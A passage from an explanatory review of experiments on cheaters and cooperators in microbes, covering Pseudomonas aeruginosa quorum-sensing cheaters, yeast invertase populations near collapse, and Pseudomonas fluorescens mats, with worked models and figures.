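That check may be valuable outside the laboratory. In the doctoral dissertation *Evolution of Developmental Gene Regulation in the Myxobacteria*, Chen (2015) traced *pxr* to a single origin at the base of a suborder of myxobacteria and found that most species in the group still have it, with few changes. A useless gene would probably have decayed over that time. In the five-cycle experiment, cells went straight from rich broth to agar without food, so they had little use for a mechanism that detects when food is running low. In soil, food may dwindle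 gradually or return after a short gap. If Phoenix behaves like GJV1 without *pxr*, it would sometimes start building fruiting bodies there while its neighbours were still feeding and dividing, and the mutation that saved it in the laboratory could be a handicap.

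## Pseudomonas aeruginosa: collapse when food must be digested outside the cell

Unlike *Myxococcus* cells, which need one another only when they starve, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can be made to depend on cooperation for all its food. Researchers do this by feeding it only protein, usually casein from milk. The cells secrete proteases that digest the casein outside the cell, and any cell nearby can absorb the pieces.

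### How quorum sensing gives cheaters an opening

The main protease is elastase, and quorum sensing controls its production. When cells are dense enough, the signal molecule they release builds up and binds a protein inside them called LasR, which switches on dozens of genes, including the one for elastase.

A mutant without a working *lasR* gene does not respond to the signal, so it spends no resources on elastase or the other products that LasR switches on. On casein, it is an obligate cheater. Such mutants appear within 100 generations on casein, according to *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions*, typically through a change to a single letter of DNA.

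Feng, Kostylev and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, measured when cheaters gain on cooperators. Cheaters that started at 1% of the population reached 24% within a day, a 31-fold rise in the ratio of cheaters to cooperators. Those that started at 10% reached only 17% in the first 12 hours. In both cases the advantage then faded. The cheaters' share rose again at around 60 hours because the medium had become alkaline and cooperators were dying faster than cheaters. A single measurement at the end of a long culture can therefore reflect both the benefit of not making protease and the cheaters' better tolerance of stale medium.

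The cheaters' advantage shrinks as they become common, and in most experiments the population survives them. Feng and colleagues report that cheaters usually level off at 30–50% when researchers transfer cultures daily on casein. *Seeding Public Goods Is Essential for Maintaining Cooperation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Loarca, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of another strain in which none of nine cultures collapsed over 30 daily transfers. That medium contained ammonium chloride, which supplies nitrogen. When casein had to supply the nitrogen as well, one culture in nine collapsed.

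### Casein with and without ammonium sulfate

Nitrogen made a much larger difference in the laboratory strain PAO1. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters in Populations of Pseudomonas*, grew it on casein with or without ammonium sulfate, a nitrogen source that, unlike casein, does not need digesting. After the first few days, they moved 50 microlitres of culture into 4 millilitres of fresh medium every 24 hours. This 80-fold dilution meant the cells had to double more than six times a day to maintain their numbers.

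One experiment started with cooperators alone, in media with and without ammonium sulfate. Cheaters arose by mutation within 15 days in four of five cultures in each medium. With ammonium sulfate, cheaters levelled off at about 27% of the population, and the populations kept growing. Without it, cheaters passed 60%, after which the populations did not grow when transferred, and cell density fell by 90–99%.

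If that fall took place over a single transfer, it is close to what dilution alone would cause, since an 80-fold dilution with no regrowth removes nearly 99% of the cells. A 90% fall means the cells multiplied about eightfold in a day when they needed to multiply eightyfold. The tubes still contained living cells, but a few more transfers would have eliminated a population that had stopped growing, unless a mutation rescued it first.

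A separate seven-day experiment started with 1% cheaters. With ammonium sulfate, the cheaters settled at about 20%. Without it, they increased rapidly in all five populations, four of which collapsed.

Yan and colleagues also mixed the two types in equal numbers and counted them a day later. Without ammonium sulfate, cheaters rose from 50% to 79%. At the highest dose, they ended at 44%, which is too close to 50% to show a decline, but they had clearly stopped gaining. The cheaters' advantage therefore disappeared in time only in the medium with ammonium sulfate. If their advantage without it were the same at every share of the population, cheaters that began at 1% would reach 35% after three days and 67% after four, which fits a collapse within a week.

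Yan and colleagues attribute the stability to hydrogen cyanide, a poison that cooperators make from the amino acid glycine and that harms cheaters more than cooperators. When ammonium sulfate is present, the cells break down less glycine for nitrogen, so more is left to make cyanide.

This explanation is disputed. Smith, Cozart and colleagues (2019), in *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*, found that cheaters did equally well beside cooperators that could and could not make cyanide. But Chen, Traxler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing*, saw all 11 of their mixed cultures without cyanide genes stop growing within five transfers unless the cells carried a particular virus. An older explanation is that cells without ammonium sulfate have to get their nitrogen from casein too, which makes quorum sensing a greater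 burden on the cell. The dispute is about what restrains the cheaters when ammonium sulfate is present, and doesn't cast doubt on the collapses without it.

### What happens when the old enzyme is washed away

Each daily transfer carries over cells and some liquid, which contains protease made the day before. Loarca and colleagues tested whether this matters by rinsing the cells in salt solution before every transfer. They grew a laboratory strain and a strain from a burn patient in casein medium with ammonium chloride.

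Growth of the washed cultures collapsed after seven transfers in both strains, as the cheaters' share rose abruptly. Only three of the eight unwashed cultures collapsed, none before the 24th transfer. Mixtures plated immediately after washing contained the same proportion of cheaters as before, so washing did not selectively kill cooperators.

Without the old enzyme, cells had to make a new supply before they could feed. Washed cooperators started growing after 9 hours instead of 2, and washed mixtures after 12 hours instead of 3. Cheaters slowed the cooperators' growth by 38% in washed cultures but had no effect on it in unwashed ones.

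Loarca and colleagues then restored the enzyme in some washed cultures by adding a protease from another bacterium, *Streptomyces griseus*, from the fifth transfer. Those cultures did not collapse, and the cheaters' share fell. A small dose of predigested protein also prevented collapse. These tests are good evidence that the washed populations collapsed because they lacked the public good, since restoring either the enzyme or its product was enough to prevent it.

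### Cheaters in a chemostat

A chemostat also removes enzyme, but gradually and at the same rate as it removes cells. Lynn and colleagues used one to follow a collapse as it happened. They replaced casein with gelatin because casein forms clumps that interfere with measurements of optical density, the amount of light a culture blocks, which is used to estimate how many cells it contains.

They first checked in ordinary flasks that the strains behaved as cooperator and cheater. On gelatin, cooperators grew from an optical density of 0.05 to about 0.8, while *lasR* mutants stayed near 0.05. Mutants that started at 1% of a mixture rose to 4.3% in 36 hours, with a relative fitness of 1.4.

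Each chemostat culture then started at an optical density of 0.05 and grew with the pump off for one to two days. The researchers then ran the pump for about eight days. Cooperators had grown at 0.17 per hour in flasks, and the pump removed cells at 0.12 per hour, so a drop of only about 30% in the cooperators' growth rate would have been enough to start a decline.

Two cultures containing only cooperators dipped when the pump was turned on, then held steady at an optical density of about 0.30. Four mixed cultures that started with 10% cheaters grew while the pump was off and declined once it was on. Three of them fell below the limit of detection, and the fourth fell to about 0.05.

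These results are among the clearest demonstrations of a collapsing tragedy, because the researchers measured total density directly and had cooperator-only cultures for comparison. Although density fell below the detection limit, Lynn and colleagues recovered living bacteria from all three collapsed cultures at the end. They estimate that a vessel at that limit, an optical density of about 0.001, still contains around 100 million cells. Even if growth had stopped, the pump would have needed about six more days to remove that many. Extinction is the expected end of the trend, and their mathematical model supports it, but the experiment ended before it happened.

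### Why the four cultures diverged

The cheaters' share changed differently from culture to culture. Lynn and colleagues could trace some of the differences by testing the surviving bacteria in two ways. They identified cheaters as colonies that left no clear halo on milk plates, which meant they made no protease. They also tested for antibiotic resistance, because the cheaters they had added carried a resistance gene. A cheater without that resistance had almost certainly descended from a cooperator during the experiment.

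| Culture | Density at the end | Cheaters' share | Proposed mutation | Evidence for the mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate 1 | Below detection | Levelled off near 80% | Added cheater evolved faster growth | All 3 isolates fitter than the added cheater |
| Replicate 2 | About 0.05 | Rose, then fell to a low level | Cooperator evolved faster growth | Simulation only |
| Replicate 3 | Below detection | Levelled off near 80% | Added cheater evolved faster growth | 2 of 3 isolates fitter |
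| Replicate 4 | Below detection | Levelled off near 80% | Cooperator gave rise to a new, faster-growing cheater | All 3 isolates fitter |

In Replicate 4, the new cheater eventually displaced the one that the researchers had added. A new cheater also seems to have arisen from the cooperators in Replicate 2, but it later disappeared. Lynn and colleagues suggest that a faster-growing cooperator then evolved there and suppressed the cheaters. When they added such a cooperator to their model, the cheaters' share fell but the density did not recover, much as in the real culture.

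Lynn and colleagues did not test any cooperators from Replicate 2, however, so this remains a hypothesis. The simulation also needed the new cooperator's maximum growth rate to be nearly three times the original, and they acknowledge that a single mutation did not reproduce the whole course of events. The cooperators might instead have acquired a mutation that let them keep more of the digested food. It is also unclear whether the population would have persisted at a density of 0.05 or was only declining more slowly than the others.

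The evidence for faster-growing cheaters is better, because the researchers measured the isolates' fitness when grown with the original cooperator. For Replicates 1 and 3, though, they had picked the isolates that formed the largest colonies, so the results show that faster-growing cheaters had evolved but provide little evidence of how common they were.

The mutations probably did not cause the collapse. Density began to fall as soon as the pump started, before a rare mutant would have had time to spread. In the model, a mixture of the original cooperator and cheater collapses without any new mutations.

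### Why the two types cannot coexist in the model

The model extends the chemostat equations that Schuster and colleagues analysed by adding quorum sensing. As before, X₁ is the density of cooperators, X₂ that of cheaters, F the growth rate that the digested food allows, and D the dilution rate. Let Q be the fraction of its resources that a cooperator spends on making protease. Then

dX₁/dt = X₁((1 − Q)F − D)

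dX₂/dt = X₂(F − D)

Cooperators and cheaters cannot coexist at steady densities. That would require (1 − Q)F and F to both equal D, which is possible only if Q is zero. But if Q is zero, cooperators make no enzyme, so the digested food runs out, F falls to zero, and neither type can replace the cells that the pump removes.

Cooperators and cheaters also cannot coexist in repeating cycles. The ratio of cooperators to cheaters would have to recover during each cycle, but, as in the simpler equations, it never does.

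The same equations show how fast cheaters invade. Suppose that cooperators alone are holding steady, so that (1 − Q)F = D. A few cheaters then arrive, too few to affect the food supply. Their numbers grow at the rate

F − D = F − (1 − Q)F = QF

To put a figure on this rate, we need Q, which depends on how dense the cooperators are:

Q = q × X₁² / (X₁² + K²)

Here q is the largest fraction that a cooperator ever spends on enzyme, and K is the density at which it spends half of that. (In the equations from Schuster and colleagues, q had the opposite meaning, the fraction left for growth.) Lynn and colleagues obtained q = 0.61 and K = 0.045 grams of dry cells per litre by fitting the model to their data, with D = 0.121 per hour. On their scale, an optical density of 0.30 corresponds to 0.144 grams per litre. At that density,

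Q = 0.61 × 0.144² / (0.144² + 0.045²) ≈ 0.56

F = D / (1 − Q) ≈ 0.27 per hour

QF ≈ 0.15 per hour

Rare cheaters would therefore double about every 4.6 hours, even after the losses to the pump, while the cooperators only held their numbers.

At this rate, the two cultures of cooperators alone may also have been close to collapse, although they held steady for eight days. By the end of the experiment, 3% of the colonies from one and 5% from the other no longer made protease. If an optical density of 0.001 means 100 million cells, a culture at 0.30 contains about 30 billion. One mutant cell would need roughly 30 doublings to make up 4% of them, which would take just under six days. The model would therefore give roughly the observed percentages if a cheater arose within the first few days. At the same rate, cheaters at 5% would outnumber cooperators about 20 hours later.

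The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Lynn and colleagues ran a million simulations, of which about 48,000 reproduced the broad pattern of the data. They narrowed these down to 15, chose the best match by eye and then adjusted it. Other combinations of values might fit nearly as well, and the fitted q is close to the top of the range they considered plausible (0.04 to 0.63). A smaller Q would slow the invasion but not prevent it. If Q were 0.25, for example, cheaters would still double about every 17 hours.

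Cooperators also could not avoid collapse by making very little enzyme. In simulations that varied q along with one other parameter at a time, they needed a q of at least about 0.25 to make enough enzyme to survive the dilution on their own. Making more enzyme secures their food but gives cheaters a larger advantage.

The argument also assumes perfect mixing, which gives every cell the same access to digested food. In *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Dalziel (2025) modelled a chemostat in which some cooperators live in a biofilm, a layer of cells and slime on the vessel wall that retains part of their enzyme. They used only conditions in which cooperators could persist without cheaters. When they added cheaters, all types coexisted in 74% of the simulations, and the whole population collapsed in fewer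 than 0.1%. However, the model allows only cooperators to live in the biofilm, and the result might change if cheaters could settle there too.

### Why cheaters level off near 80%

Although the ratio of cooperators to cheaters can never recover, the cheaters in the chemostat stopped short of fixation. The fitted model shows how quickly their advantage fades as cooperators become sparse:

| Optical density of cooperators | Resources spent on enzyme (Q) | How much faster cheaters grow before losses to the pump |
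|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 56% | 125% |
| 0.094 | 31% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Cheaters grow more than twice as fast as cooperators at an optical density of 0.30, but at almost the same rate at 0.01. This explains how the flask experiment could give a relative fitness of only 1.4. That figure corresponds to an average Q of about 0.29, which is reasonable for a culture that spent part of its time at low density.

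Cheaters have to increase 36-fold relative to cooperators to go from 10% to 80% of the population, which would take about 24 hours at their full advantage of 0.15 per hour. The cultures ran for about ten days, including the period before the pump started. If the cheaters had kept their full advantage throughout, cooperators would have become extremely rare. Lynn and colleagues proved that in their model the cheaters' share always approaches a constant value at which cooperators are still present.

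The real cheaters levelled off at a higher share than the fitted model predicts, which is one reason Lynn and colleagues looked for faster-growing mutants. A cheater with a growth advantage besides not making the enzyme could keep increasing its share after cooperators stop making it, but not for long, because all types were running out of food.

When cooperators stop making enzyme, they save the resources it required but do not recover. The enzyme already in the vessel washes out with a half-life of 5.7 hours, and the supply of digested food falls with it. Cooperators and cheaters then both wash out, with cooperators still making up about a fifth of the cells.

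Removing the cheaters at that stage might not save the culture. In the simpler model from Schuster and colleagues, even cooperators alone wash out if they start with too little enzyme, food and cell mass. A boundary called a separatrix divides the starting conditions that lead to survival from those that lead to extinction. A culture that cheaters have thinned may already be on the extinction side. Quorum sensing probably makes recovery harder, since sparse cooperators make less enzyme per cell.

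However, low density alone does not make the cultures collapse. Every culture started at an optical density of 0.05, well below the 0.094 at which cooperators make enzyme at half their maximum rate. They still grew, because the pump was off and no cells or enzyme were washing away.

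## Yeast on sucrose: cheaters dominate, and collapse waits for a shock

In the chemostat model, a separatrix divides the cultures that survive from those that wash out. Researchers have mapped such a boundary in living populations of baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, by starting many small cultures under different initial conditions and recording which ones died. In these populations, the damage from cheaters appears only when conditions suddenly worsen.

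### Why small yeast populations die

Sucrose, or table sugar, is a glucose joined to a fructose, and yeast splits the two with an enzyme called invertase. The cells release invertase into the thin space between the cell membrane and the cell wall. The cell that made the enzyme captures only about 1% of the resulting glucose and fructose. The rest drifts away, and any cell can absorb it. This escaping sugar makes invertase a public good, even though the enzyme itself stays in the producer's wall.

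In a sparse culture, the escaped sugar is too dilute to help much, and the cells grow slowly on what they retain. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) examined the consequences in populations that contained only producers. The cells grew about 40% faster at intermediate densities than at low ones. Under daily batch transfer, populations that started above a critical density settled at a stable size, and those that started below it died out. Near the critical density, some replicate populations survived and others died out.

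A 40% difference in growth rate can determine whether a population survives because it compounds over the day. If well-fed cells double 11 times in a day, they multiply about 2,000-fold. Cells growing at the slower rate would double fewer than 8 times and multiply only about 230-fold. At any dilution between those two figures, only a dense population grows fast enough to replace its losses.

The measured range was similar. At 250-fold daily dilution, populations always reached a stable density. Between 500-fold and 1,600-fold, they survived only if they started above a critical density. As dilution increased, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until the two met, and at higher dilutions populations always died.

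### Plotting population size against the cooperators' share

Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, added cheaters to this system. The cheaters lacked *SUC2*, the gene for invertase. They gave the two strains different fluorescent colours so that a machine could count each type, and grew the mixtures in 200-microlitre wells. Every 23.5 hours they diluted each culture 667-fold, so the cells had to double about every 2.5 hours to maintain their numbers. Earlier experiments had reset every culture to the same density at the start of each growth cycle, which hid how population size and the cooperators' share affected each other.

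The strains also differed in *HIS3*, a gene yeast needs to make the amino acid histidine. The cheaters had a working copy, but the cooperators' copy was defective, so they had to take histidine from the medium. This may account for part of the cheaters' advantage.

Sanchez and Gore found a pattern when they plotted each culture's total density against its share of cooperators. The first few mixtures had seemed to behave erratically when they plotted the two measures separately over time. On the combined plot, each culture's daily measurements traced a path. Sanchez and Gore followed 60 cultures with different starting densities and shares for five days, and for eight days they followed another 60 that began near the eventual equilibrium.

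Some paths led to extinction, and the others spiralled inward to an equilibrium at which both types survived. The separatrix is the line on the plot that divides these two groups of paths. A population with few cooperators has to be larger to survive than one with many.

The spirals come from a feedback between population size and the cooperators' share. When cooperators are plentiful, they release enough sugar for all the cells to grow quickly, and cheaters grow fastest because they make no invertase. The cooperators' share then falls, less sugar enters the medium, and the population shrinks. In the sparser culture, the sugar that cooperators keep gives them the advantage, so their share recovers and the population grows again, with each swing smaller than the last.

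At equilibrium, only 8.6% of the cells were cooperators, but the population still reached 57,800 cells per microlitre, compared with 59,600 for cooperators alone. This 3% difference may just be measurement error, since the standard errors were 2,100 and 1,600. When cheaters invaded a population of pure cooperators, it stayed on the surviving side of the separatrix, so the spread of cheaters alone did not cause a collapse.

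Cheaters do not take over completely because cooperators keep 1% of the sugar they digest. In the chemostat equations of Lynn and colleagues, all the digested food is shared, and the ratio of cooperators to cheaters can never recover. In yeast it can, because the private 1% gives cooperators a larger advantage when they are rarer. If all cells share the escaped sugar equally, each cooperator gets about 2% more sugar than a cheater when half the cells are cooperators, about 12% more when 8.6% are, and about twice as much when only 1% are. Extra sugar also matters more when sugar is scarce, because well-fed cells gain little from it.

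### How a population can die while cooperators gain share

Below the separatrix, the cooperators' share rises as the population dies. With little sugar in the medium, cooperators grow slowly on the sugar they retain and cheaters grow even more slowly, and neither grows fast enough to replace the cells that dilution removes. In an invented example, if cooperators multiply 300-fold a day and cheaters 100-fold, a daily 667-fold dilution shrinks both groups, but cheaters shrink faster.

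| Day | Cooperators per microlitre | Cheaters per microlitre | All cells per microlitre | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 18 | 25% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 75% |

Natural selection favours the cooperators every day, but their absolute fitness is too low to sustain the population. Even if the culture lasted long enough to become all cooperators, it would keep shrinking by more than half each day.

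These deaths do not fit the strict definition of a collapsing tragedy, because the experimenters set the starting densities, the cheaters then lost share, and a pure population would also have died if it had been sparse enough. Cheaters matter here because they increase the number of cells a population needs to survive.

### Testing the populations under stress

The equilibrium with both cooperators and cheaters lies much closer to the separatrix, the boundary between survival and collapse, than the equilibrium with cooperators alone. Sanchez and Gore therefore expected mixed populations to be easier to kill, and tested this with sudden changes in dilution.

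| Change from the usual 667-fold dilution | Pure populations that survived | Mixed populations that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-fold for one day, then back to 667-fold | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Sudden, lasting increase to 1,739-fold | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Increase to 1,333-fold, then to 1,739-fold ten days later | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

If cheaters made no difference, a split as complete as the one after the one-day shock would occur by chance about once in 460 experiments. Sanchez and Gore repeated the test with ten strengths of shock and estimated that the largest shock a mixed population can survive is about a fifth of the largest a pure population can survive.

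The difference came from the number of cells that could make invertase. After a 32,000-fold dilution, a well from a pure population would contain about 370 cells and one from a mixed population about 360, but only about 31 of the cells in the mixed well could make invertase.

Mixed populations could survive a lasting increase to 1,739-fold dilution, since all six did when they reached it in two steps. According to the researchers' model, harsher dilution moves both the separatrix and the equilibrium. Populations need more cells or more cooperators to survive, and the equilibrium share of cooperators is higher. After a sudden increase, a mixed population still has the low share of cooperators that suited the old conditions, which now puts it on the extinction side of the separatrix. The smaller step to 1,333-fold leaves it on the survival side, where cooperators can gain share before the next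 increase. Mixed populations also survived when the researchers raised the dilution gradually.

Sanchez and Gore tested only dilution, though they expect changes in temperature, sugar or acidity to have similar effects. Dai and colleagues had earlier exposed populations without cheaters to a day of high salt. Those under low daily dilution recovered, while those under higher dilution died, so salt can also push such populations across the boundary.

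### Why a normal population size hid the problem

Sanchez and Gore measured density at the end of each day's growth, when the nutrients in the medium, rather than the number of cooperators, limited the population. The density of cooperators had fallen from about 60,000 per microlitre in a pure population to about 5,000 in a population with cheaters, but the remaining cooperators could still digest enough sucrose in a day to support nearly as many cells in total.

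A population made up only of cooperators can make far more invertase than it normally needs, and this spare capacity helps it recover from a severe dilution. When cheaters replace most of the cooperators, the spare capacity disappears, but the daily cell count changes little. According to MIT News' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*, the researchers would not have known that 90% of the cells were cheaters without labelling the two types.

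The number of cooperators could also have given a false impression of the population's health, because it was highest at dilutions just below those that caused collapse. Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, grew mixed populations at a range of dilutions and found that they collapsed above about 2,000-fold. As dilution approached that limit, the number of cooperators at equilibrium rose because fewer cheaters were competing with them.

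A better warning is slow recovery from small disturbances. At 1,333-fold dilution, Chen and colleagues estimated that about 83% of any small displacement from equilibrium remained a day later, so recovering halfway would take nearly four days. Closer to the limit, that fraction approached 100%. Replicate populations also varied more in size. Dai and colleagues saw similar changes in pure populations, where fluctuations typically stayed correlated for less than two days at first and for more than a week later.

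These signs would be hard to detect outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues estimated recovery from 30 replicate populations at each of eight dilutions. When they looked at one strain at a time, neither the time to return to equilibrium nor the correlation between successive days increased significantly. They also compared mixed populations under different dilutions, so their results do not show whether slow recovery would reveal cheaters at a single, ordinary dilution.

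### Is making invertase really cooperation?

In *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) argue that words such as "cooperation", "cheater" and "public good" have misled researchers about invertase. In evolutionary game theory, these words imply that non-producers will displace producers in a well-mixed culture. That expectation comes from the standard replicator equation, which assumes that both types would grow equally well if they had no effect on each other. Yeast on sucrose breaks this assumption, because a rare producer keeps about 1% of the sugar it breaks down and so grows much faster than a rare non-producer. On this view, coexistence surprised researchers only because they had applied a theory that did not fit.

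To illustrate the point, Tarnita and Traulsen use two types whose interactions alone would drive the producers extinct. If the producers' own growth rate is more than 25% higher than the non-producers', both types survive. In one version, where it is twice as high, the densities of producers (n₁) and non-producers (n₂) follow

dn₁/dt = n₁(2 − 3n₁ − 5n₂)

dn₂/dt = n₂(1 + n₁ − 4n₂)

Setting both rates to zero gives n₁ ≈ 0.18 and n₂ ≈ 0.29, a total of 0.47. Producers alone would reach 0.67, so the invasion of non-producers reduces the population by about 30%. This reduction is a component tragedy in the sense of Rankin and colleagues, even though the two types coexist and the replicator equation does not apply.

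The term "cheater" does not depend on the replicator equation either. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, used yeast strains that pass West and Griffin's growth test. On sucrose, the producer grows alone and the non-producer does not, but when the two are mixed equally, non-producers make up about 70% of the population within a day. Long before 2025, researchers had also stopped assuming that producers must disappear. Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, compared the system to a snowdrift game, in which contributors keep some of the benefit. Allen and Nowak explain that coexistence is possible in such games.

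The word "cooperation" is harder to defend. If yeast evolved to make invertase because of the 1% of the sugar that each producing cell keeps, the 99% that diffuses away is only a by-product, like the elephant dung that beetles use in West and Griffin's example.

Evidence from nature gives this objection some support. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, found that all 110 wild strains they examined made invertase. The only genetic variants were three strains from sucrose-rich nectar, which had extra copies of the invertase gene and made more of the enzyme. Differences in invertase production may therefore reflect how much sucrose is available locally, rather than exploitation. Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*, reports that about a tenth of yeast strains make no invertase, but the findings may not conflict because,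 according to Tarnita and Traulsen, Bozdag and Greig's strains belonged to a related species, *Saccharomyces paradoxus*.

Whether "tragedy" fits depends on what one measures. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a mixture of producers and cheaters could outperform producers alone. In Sanchez and Gore's experiment, cheaters hardly changed the population's size but greatly reduced its ability to survive a shock. A definition of tragedy based only on output would miss that harm. The labels "cheater" and "cooperator" usefully describe how strains perform in growth tests, but they do not explain why yeast evolved invertase or imply that producers will disappear.

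### Cells that evolved to keep more of the sugar

Sanchez and Gore's experiments lasted days or a few weeks, which left little time for new mutations to spread. Raj and Saini grew six mixtures on sucrose for about 200 generations, diluting them 100-fold each day. Each mixture started with equal numbers of producers and non-producers. Producers fell to about 30% after the first day but made up about 70% by the end, and their share rose in all six lines.

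On glucose, fructose or a mixture of the two, the original strains stayed roughly equal over a day. The producers were therefore at a disadvantage only when the cells needed invertase, which is good evidence that making it reduces a cell's fitness.

To find out which type had changed, Raj and Saini mixed evolved producers with the original cheaters, and evolved cheaters with the original producers. After a day, the evolved producers made up about half of their mixture, rather than 30%. The evolved cheaters did no better than their ancestors had. The producers had therefore improved, although they did not grow measurably faster alone.

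In all six lines, the producers had gained extra copies of DNA regions containing genes for sugar transporters, the proteins that bring glucose and fructose into the cell. Three lines also had an extra copy of the invertase gene. Most lines had extra copies of genes for enzymes that may help split sucrose inside the cell, where the products cannot drift to neighbours. Raj and Saini conclude that the producers had privatized more of the resource, keeping a larger fraction of the sugar they released from sucrose.

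Their model shows why this would help. Let x be the producers' share of the population, r the amount of sugar each producer releases from sucrose, and α the fraction it keeps. Then

sugar per producer = αr + (1 − α)rx

sugar per non-producer = (1 − α)rx

Fitness rises with sugar but levels off when sugar is plentiful, and making invertase lowers producers' fitness by a fixed amount. The two types coexist at the producer share where the fitness gained from the private sugar, αr, equals this loss. As an example with invented values, let r be 10, maximum fitness be 1, with half of it reached at 1 unit of sugar, and the loss from making invertase be 0.01. Producers then settle at 21% of the population if they keep 1% of the sugar, 34% if they keep 2%, and 53% if they keep 4%. A small change in how much sugar producers keep can therefore greatly change their share of the population.

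The evidence for privatization in the real cells is indirect. Raj and Saini inferred it from the genomes and did not measure how much sugar the cells kept, and biologists know little about the particular transporters involved. Producers that evolved on sucrose without cheaters competed against the original cheaters about as well as producers that had evolved alongside cheaters, so the change may have been an adaptation to scarce sugar that also happened to protect against cheating. In one-day tests, evolved producers only kept their share of an equal mixture, which does not fully explain how they reached about 70% in the long experiment.

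If producers did keep more sugar, the evolved mixtures should be more likely to survive a shock than Sanchez and Gore's. The evolved mixtures contained a much larger share of cooperators, and each cooperator would depend less on its neighbours when the culture was sparse. Raj and Saini did not expose the mixtures to a shock to test this.

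## Cheaters that break up multicellular groups: bacterial mats, slime moulds and a fungus

The cheaters in the yeast experiments lived on sugar that cooperators released. In other species, cooperators build a structure out of their own cells, as *Myxococcus* does when it forms a fruiting body, and cheaters live inside it. If the structure fails, the group is lost, but most of its cells may survive. Cheaters can therefore destroy one group after another without the population dying out.

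### A bacterial mat that sinks

When *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a relative of *P. aeruginosa*, grows in unshaken broth, the cells soon use up most of the oxygen below the surface. Within about two days, mutants appear that make large amounts of a sticky, cellulose-based polymer. The polymer keeps daughter cells attached after division, and the clump spreads into a mat across the surface, with air above it and food below.

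The mat is a public good because every cell in it gets oxygen, whether or not it makes polymer. Ackermann and Chao (2004) note in *Evolution of Cooperation* that the polymer builds the mat and also directs most of the benefit to other producers, by gluing cells to their daughters.

In 2003, Paul Rainey and Katrina Rainey measured how much making the polymer slows growth. They grew equal numbers of mat-forming and free-living cells together for 24 hours, while food and oxygen were still plentiful. The mat-formers' growth rate was only 80% of the free-living cells'. At that rate, if free-living cells double 17 times in a day, mat-formers leave about a tenth as many descendants. The mat-formers take over the surface later, when the broth runs short of oxygen.

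Rainey and Rainey then started cultures with mat-formers alone and followed them for ten days. By day five, mutants had appeared that built no mat and grew much like the free-living ancestor. In the early days, these mutants did better alongside mat-formers than by themselves, so they were cheaters. The ones inside the mat got oxygen without making polymer.

Between the second and third days, the mat thickened from a fine film into a solid sheet that kept oxygen out of the broth, and the density of free cells below it fell from about 6.5 billion to 110 million per millilitre. A two-millimetre layer of oil caused a similar fall. The researchers looked for a virus that might have killed the cells and found none.

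By day three, cheaters made up 24% of the cells in the mat. Rainey and Rainey loaded three-day-old mats with glass beads to test their strength. A mat of cooperators alone held 432 milligrams before it collapsed, while a mat with 24% cheaters held 79 milligrams. If strength depended only on the share of cells making polymer, the mixed mat would have held about 330 milligrams. Ackermann and Chao attribute the sinking to the cheaters' added mass, but the bead test cannot separate the effect of extra weight from that of having less polymer.

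Mats with cheaters collapsed abruptly after day four. Mats without cheaters lasted longer, but eventually grew too heavy and slowly sank into the airless broth. The population survived in both cases, so this was not a collapsing tragedy. The cheaters are not obligate cheaters, because they can live in broth without a mat, and mutation kept producing new mat-formers after each collapse.

### Lines that need their cheaters

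A sunken mat leaves no daughter mats itself, but its cheaters can if they survive as free cells and some of their descendants mutate back into mat-formers. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) tested whether cheaters could serve as a mat's means of reproduction, much as eggs and sperm do for an animal.

Each line began with a single colony of mat-formers, which had six days to build a mat, keep it intact and produce free cells by mutation. The researchers then moved the free cells to fresh broth, and the cells had three days to produce new mat-formers. One colony of the most common mat-forming type started the next generation. A line that failed at any of these steps counted as extinct.

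In the first trial, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation. Most failed because their mats had produced too few cheaters by day six, not because cheaters had destroyed the mats.

The researchers called a line "extinct" if no colonies of free cells grew when they spread a sample equivalent to 25 billionths of a millilitre on a plate. Free cells had to reach about 40 million per millilitre, or 240 million in the whole culture, for the plate to show one colony on average. Many of the "extinct" lines must therefore have contained living cheaters, and most still had living mat-formers. The rule simulated an environment in which a mat has to release many free cells to leave any descendants.

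The second experiment also had 120 lines, divided into 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, the researchers replaced it with a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. About five of the eight lines failed in each generation. Without replacement, fewer than one of the 120 lines would be expected to survive six generations at that rate, which agrees with the first trial. With replacement, every population still had living lines after ten generations. In the rare cases when all eight lines failed together, the researchers restarted the population with a line from elsewhere in the experiment.

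When surviving lines replace failed ones, selection can act on whole lines. Suppose a population has eight lines, seven with a 60% chance each of failing per generation and one with a 20% chance (the numbers are invented). On average, 40% of the first kind survive and 80% of the second, so the odds of the better kind double each generation, from 1:7 to 2:7, 4:7 and 8:7. After three generations, the better kind would hold about half the places, unless the one original line failed early. The growth rate of its cells affects this result only if it changes the risk of failure.

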